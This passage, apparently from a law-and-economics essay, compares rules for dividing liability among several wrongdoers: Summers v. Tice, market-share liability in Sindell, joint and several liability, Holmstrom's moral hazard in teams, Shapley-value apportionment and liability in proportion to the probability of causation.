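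In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California moved the burden of proof to the two hunters. Each had to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and since neither could, each was liable for all the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court restated its reasoning that both hunters had wronged Summers, who would have had no remedy if he had needed to identify which one had injured him. According to Casebriefs' *Summers v. Tice*, the hunters also had to prove how to apportion the damages if they wanted them divided.

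Once the burden of proof has moved to the defendants, doubt no longer helps them. If the damages are 100 and each hunter pays 50, Tice saves nothing by merely saying that Simonson did it. If he can prove it, his share falls from 50 to 0 and Simonson's rises to 100. The rule therefore rewards accusations only when they come with evidence, which is useful when the defendants know more than the victim. The court had already used a similar rule in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient was injured while unconscious in surgery and the doctors and nurse had to explain what they had done. The court applied the rule to the hunters even though they probably knew no more than Summers did.

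One of the hunters paid for an injury he did not cause. In a 2022 introduction to Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Bruno Deffains points out that an equal split is certain to be wrong for both defendants, since one should owe all of the damages and the other nothing. But both hunters were careless, and a hunter who had taken care would have owed nothing.

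### Two hundred drug makers

Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer, at least ten years later, in the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell developed a tumour and could not find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills her mother took. She sued eleven companies, and the appeal concerned five of them.

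The Supreme Court of California modified the hunters' rule because the company that made the pills might not have been among the five defendants. Under the modified rule, the plaintiff has to sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company must then prove that it could not have made the pills that injured her, or pay a share of the damages equal to its market share. One company had already left the case by declaring that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

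Suppose 1,000 women each suffer harm of 100, and a company with 20% of the market made the pills that injured 200 of them. It pays 20 to each of the 1,000 women, or 20,000 in total, which equals the harm its pills caused. But in any one case, there is an 80% chance that it pays a woman it never injured. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent, and added that plaintiffs could choose which companies to sue. The majority's argument depends on errors cancelling out over many cases, so it would be much weaker for a single accident.

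Market-share liability makes each company bear the full cost of its decision to sell DES, since a company that sells none owes nothing, but it gives companies less reason to make their pills safer. Suppose the company with 20% of the market had made its own pills harmless and kept its customers. Total harm would fall from 100,000 to 80,000 and its bill from 20,000 to 16,000. It would save only 4,000 by preventing harm of 20,000, unless it could prove that its pills were safe. This mattered less for DES because all the companies used the same formula.

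Whether the defendants have a reason to accuse other companies depends on who pays the shares of companies absent from the lawsuit. If the defendants sold 90% of the DES and each pays only its own share, the plaintiff recovers 90% of her damages, and no defendant gains by naming another company. If the defendants together had to pay the full damages, each would want to bring the absent companies into the lawsuit. The court allowed defendants to file claims against absent companies. *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a Supreme Court of California decision, recounts that a trial court later ruled that each company owed only its own share, and that the Court of Appeal agreed.

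### The cost of a fixed total

The company that made its pills harmless would have saved too little because it shared the benefit with its competitors. The same problem arises whenever several parties split a loss and the court sees only how large the loss is. Suppose two firms do a dangerous job together, and the expected harm to outsiders is 30. Each firm can take a precaution that costs 6 and lowers the expected harm by 10. Both firms should take the precaution, since together the two precautions cost 12 and lower the expected harm by 20.

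The table gives firm A's expected cost, including its precaution. The figures for B are the same.

| What A pays | A's choice | B takes no precaution | B takes its precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the harm | No precaution | 15 | 10 |
| Half the harm | Precaution | 16 | 11 |
| All the harm | No precaution | 30 | 20 |
| All the harm | Precaution | 26 | 16 |

A firm that bears half the harm would spend 6 on a precaution to save 5, so neither firm takes its precaution. Each loses 15, but would lose only 11 if both were careful. If each firm must pay for all the harm, its precaution saves it 10, so both firms take theirs. But together they then pay 20 in damages for an expected harm of 10.

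*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this problem in teams that share their output. It assumes that nobody can observe individual effort and that pay depends only on total output. It proves that if the members always divide exactly what they produce, no sharing rule can make the most efficient levels of effort an equilibrium.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that covers even rules with sudden jumps in pay. When output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked off, so each member's pay must fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. At the efficient level of effort, the output lost when a member slacks off slightly is worth about as much as the effort saved. With n members, total pay must therefore fall about n times as much as output. But if total pay always equals output, it can fall only as much as output does. The partners' fines had to leave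 the partnership for the same reason.

The team can solve the problem if it is willing to give up some of its money. Border's example pays each member a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom argued that this gives an outside owner a role, because the owner can keep the money the members lose. For the two firms, the state could collect the extra 10. If the victims received it, they would get 20 for harm of 10 and might stop trying to avoid accidents.

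Refunding each firm 5, whatever happens, would make the payments match the harm on average. But they would still be too high after a serious accident and too low when nothing went wrong, so an outside party would have to cover the difference.

A court that can see the precautions can do better by charging only careless firms. If both are careless, each pays 15. If only one is, it pays the whole 20. A careful firm pays nothing beyond the 6 for its precaution, so both take care, and the victims bear the remaining 10. This is why the hunters' rule could preserve care despite splitting the bill. A firm that can prove its own care also has no reason to accuse the other, whereas a careless firm could cut its bill from 30 to 15 by proving that the other was careless too.

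Holmstrom also assumes that members do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987) examines when risk-averse members can choose efficient effort while still dividing the whole output, and randomness can help them do so. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two firms must pay for all the harm to the victims, and that firm cannot recover anything from the other. The total payment is still fixed and each firm still bears half the harm on average, but a firm that is afraid enough of paying the whole bill may spend 6 to reduce it.

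### Collecting from one defendant

Ferey and Dehez distinguish three ways to make multiple wrongdoers pay. Under *joint liability*, as they use the term, each owes the full amount and has no claim against the others. Under *several liability*, each owes only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect everything from one defendant, who may then recover the others' shares from them, which is called *contribution*.

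The main advantage of joint and several liability for the victim is protection against a defendant who cannot pay. If two defendants are each responsible for 50 in damages and one is bankrupt, the victim gets 50 under several liability and 100 under joint and several liability. In the second case, the solvent defendant also pays the bankrupt one's share, so a party can end up paying for much more than its part in the harm.

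In a contribution claim, a defendant who has paid the victim accuses another party of sharing liability and asks it to pay its share. Suppose the victim collects 100 from A, and a court that found B liable would make B bear 60. If A has a 50% chance of winning and suing costs 10, A should sue, because the claim would recover 30 on average. A should not sue if B has no money, or if B's share is less than 20, because the average recovery would then be less than the cost of suing. A also has no reason to sue if the victim has already collected the right amount from each.

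When the court divides the loss according to fault, B has a reason to answer by blaming A, since every unit moved back to A saves B a unit. This is the same accusation game, but it starts later than under several liability with fault-based shares, where A and B have to argue about their shares in the victim's own lawsuit. Until the victim's claim is decided, A and B both benefit if it fails, and accusing each other might help the victim.

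*Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case that Ferey and Dehez analyse, shows the two stages. Mrs Webb, whose leg was already weakened by polio, fell on a badly kept forecourt at the bank where she worked. The hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for the full £165,953 and claimed against the hospital trust.

The Court of Appeal held the bank solely responsible for the £53,945 of damage from the fall. It assigned 25% of the remaining £112,008, for the amputation, to the bank and 75% to the trust. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. In that division, each percentage point of responsibility for the amputation was worth £1,120, which gave each side a reason to stress the other's negligence.

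### Damage done in sequence

The bank paid part of the cost of the amputation because its negligence had sent Mrs Webb to the hospital. Ferey and Dehez generalize this with the Shapley value, which divides each new piece of damage equally among the party that added it and all earlier parties.

Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, an ambulance crew makes the injury worse, and a hospital makes it worse again. The damage at each later stage would not have happened without the stages before it.

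| Stage | Damage added | Driver pays | Crew pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Hospital | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 85 | 25 | 10 |

Ferey and Dehez call a division *unobjectionable* if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused alone, and no more than the damage its absence would have prevented. Here the driver must pay between 60 and 120, the crew at most 60 and the hospital at most 30. A judge who thinks the hospital behaved worst can give it more weight, as the court did in *Webb*. The weighted Shapley values are exactly the unobjectionable divisions, so a judge can use weights to reflect any fair-minded view of fault without breaking these limits.

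The equal-weight version follows from the fixed total and two further requirements. A party's bill may not depend on damage done before it arrived, and a party that adds no damage at its own stage must pay the same as the next party. Other rules can give strange results. For example, one rule charges each party for the damage its absence would have prevented, then lowers every bill by the same amount until the bills add up to the fixed total. In this example the bills are 90, 30 and 0, with the hospital paying nothing. If the ambulance crew had caused 45 instead of 30, the hospital would be owed 5.

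The sequence also affects whom each party has reason to accuse when everyone agrees on the total damage but not on when it occurred. The driver saves 2/3 for each unit of collision damage that is attributed to the hospital stage instead, but only 1/2 if it is attributed to the ambulance stage. The crew saves 1/2 for each unit of ambulance-stage damage attributed to the collision, but only 1/6 if it is attributed to the hospital stage. The hospital saves 1/3 for each unit of hospital-stage damage attributed to either earlier stage.

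If all these claims are equally easy to make, the driver should blame the hospital and the crew should blame the driver. If the hospital blames the crew, the three form an accusation circle. If it blames the driver, the driver and the hospital accuse each other. The simpler accusation game could not predict these targets.

Ferey and Dehez care more about fairness than incentives, and they acknowledge that a fair division may not lead to efficient care. To get efficient care from two wrongdoers who act in sequence, a court may need to charge the earlier one for all the damage and the later one for everything it added. If the first causes 60 and the second adds 30, they are charged 90 and 30, which is 30 more than the total damage. Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing, from the unobjectionable divisions, the one that gives the best incentives. This compromise is sensible, but Holmstrom's result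 implies that it will sometimes be a poor substitute for the efficient charges.

Their limits also fail when either of two acts would have done all the damage alone. If each of two fires would have destroyed a house worth 100, each fire-setter should pay at least 100, because that fire alone would have done that much damage. But each should also pay at most 0, because the house would have burned anyway, so no division satisfies both limits. Under the Shapley value, each still pays 50, and Ferey and Dehez use it for such cases in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses it to divide the compensation that members of a price-fixing cartel owe.

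### Paying in proportion to probability

All these divisions require a court to know which damage came from human wrongdoing, but often the damage might instead have come from bad luck or a natural cause. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, gives the example of a lung cancer that might have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. He shows that holding a party liable only when the probability that it caused the harm exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, can distort behaviour.

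Joe, the farmer, uses an insecticide that raises his neighbour's chance of a $300 cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, the probability that the insecticide caused it is 1/3, so under a 50% threshold Joe never pays. If the insecticide raised the chance of a cold to 50% instead, that probability would be 3/5, and Joe would pay for every cold, including those that would have happened anyway.

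| Chance of a cold with spraying | Expected harm the spraying causes | Joe's average bill, 50% threshold | Joe's average bill in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| 50% | $90 | $150 | $90 |

In the first case, Joe would not spend $20 on a harmless alternative, although it would prevent $30 of harm. In the second, he would spend $120 to prevent $90 of harm. He might do better still by spraying slightly less, so that the chance of a cold fell from 50% to 39% and the probability that he caused it fell just below one half. He would then save $150 by preventing $33 of harm, and would have no reason to reduce his spraying further.

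Charging Joe in proportion to the probability that he caused the harm gives him the right incentive, because his average bill equals the average harm he causes. Market-share liability works in a similar way, using each firm's share of sales in place of the probability. The bill is still wrong in any single case, since Joe should pay for all of the harm if he caused the cold and none of it if he didn't.

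The two methods also reward accusations differently. Suppose a defendant facing a $300 claim can blame somebody else and thereby lower the court's estimate of the probability that it caused the harm by three percentage points. If liability is proportional to probability, the accusation always saves the defendant $9. Under a 50% threshold, the accusation saves $300 if the estimate falls from 52% to 49%, and nothing if it falls from 90% to 87%. A threshold therefore concentrates accusations in close cases, where the court is also most likely to make a mistake.

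Proportional payment cannot avoid Holmstrom's problem when a loss occurs only if two parties both fail. Each party is then certain to be a but-for cause, so charging each one according to the probability that it caused the loss makes both pay the full amount, and the total collected is twice the loss. Reducing the payments so that they add up to the loss weakens the incentive to take care.

The following table compares the rules. For care, it assumes that the parties can pay and do not mind risk.

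| Rule | Does it spare those who did not cause the harm? | Does it induce care? | Does it give a reason to accuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must prove who did it | Usually, but the culprit may escape too | Poorly, if proof is rarely possible | Yes, because doubt can protect every defendant |
| Burden on careless defendants (*Summers*) | No, unless they can prove their innocence | Yes, because careful parties owe nothing | Yes, but only with evidence |
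| Market share (*Sindell*) | Only on average, over many victims | For the decision to sell, but less for making a safer version | Little, if each pays only its own share |
| Equal shares of a fixed total | No | No, if a party's share of the saving is less than the precaution costs | No, unless the court adjusts shares for fault |
| Full harm charged to each | No | Yes, but the payments exceed the harm | No |
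| Joint and several liability | No, if a party must cover someone who cannot pay | Depends on the final shares | Yes, if the expected contribution exceeds the cost of claiming it |
| Shapley value for damage in sequence | Nobody pays more than their absence would have prevented | Not always | Yes, about when the damage occurred |
| Liability above a 50% probability | Not reliably | Too little or too much | Yes, in close cases |
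| Payment in proportion to probability | Only on average | Yes, if the probabilities are right and the bills need no scaling down | Yes, because each point of probability has a price |
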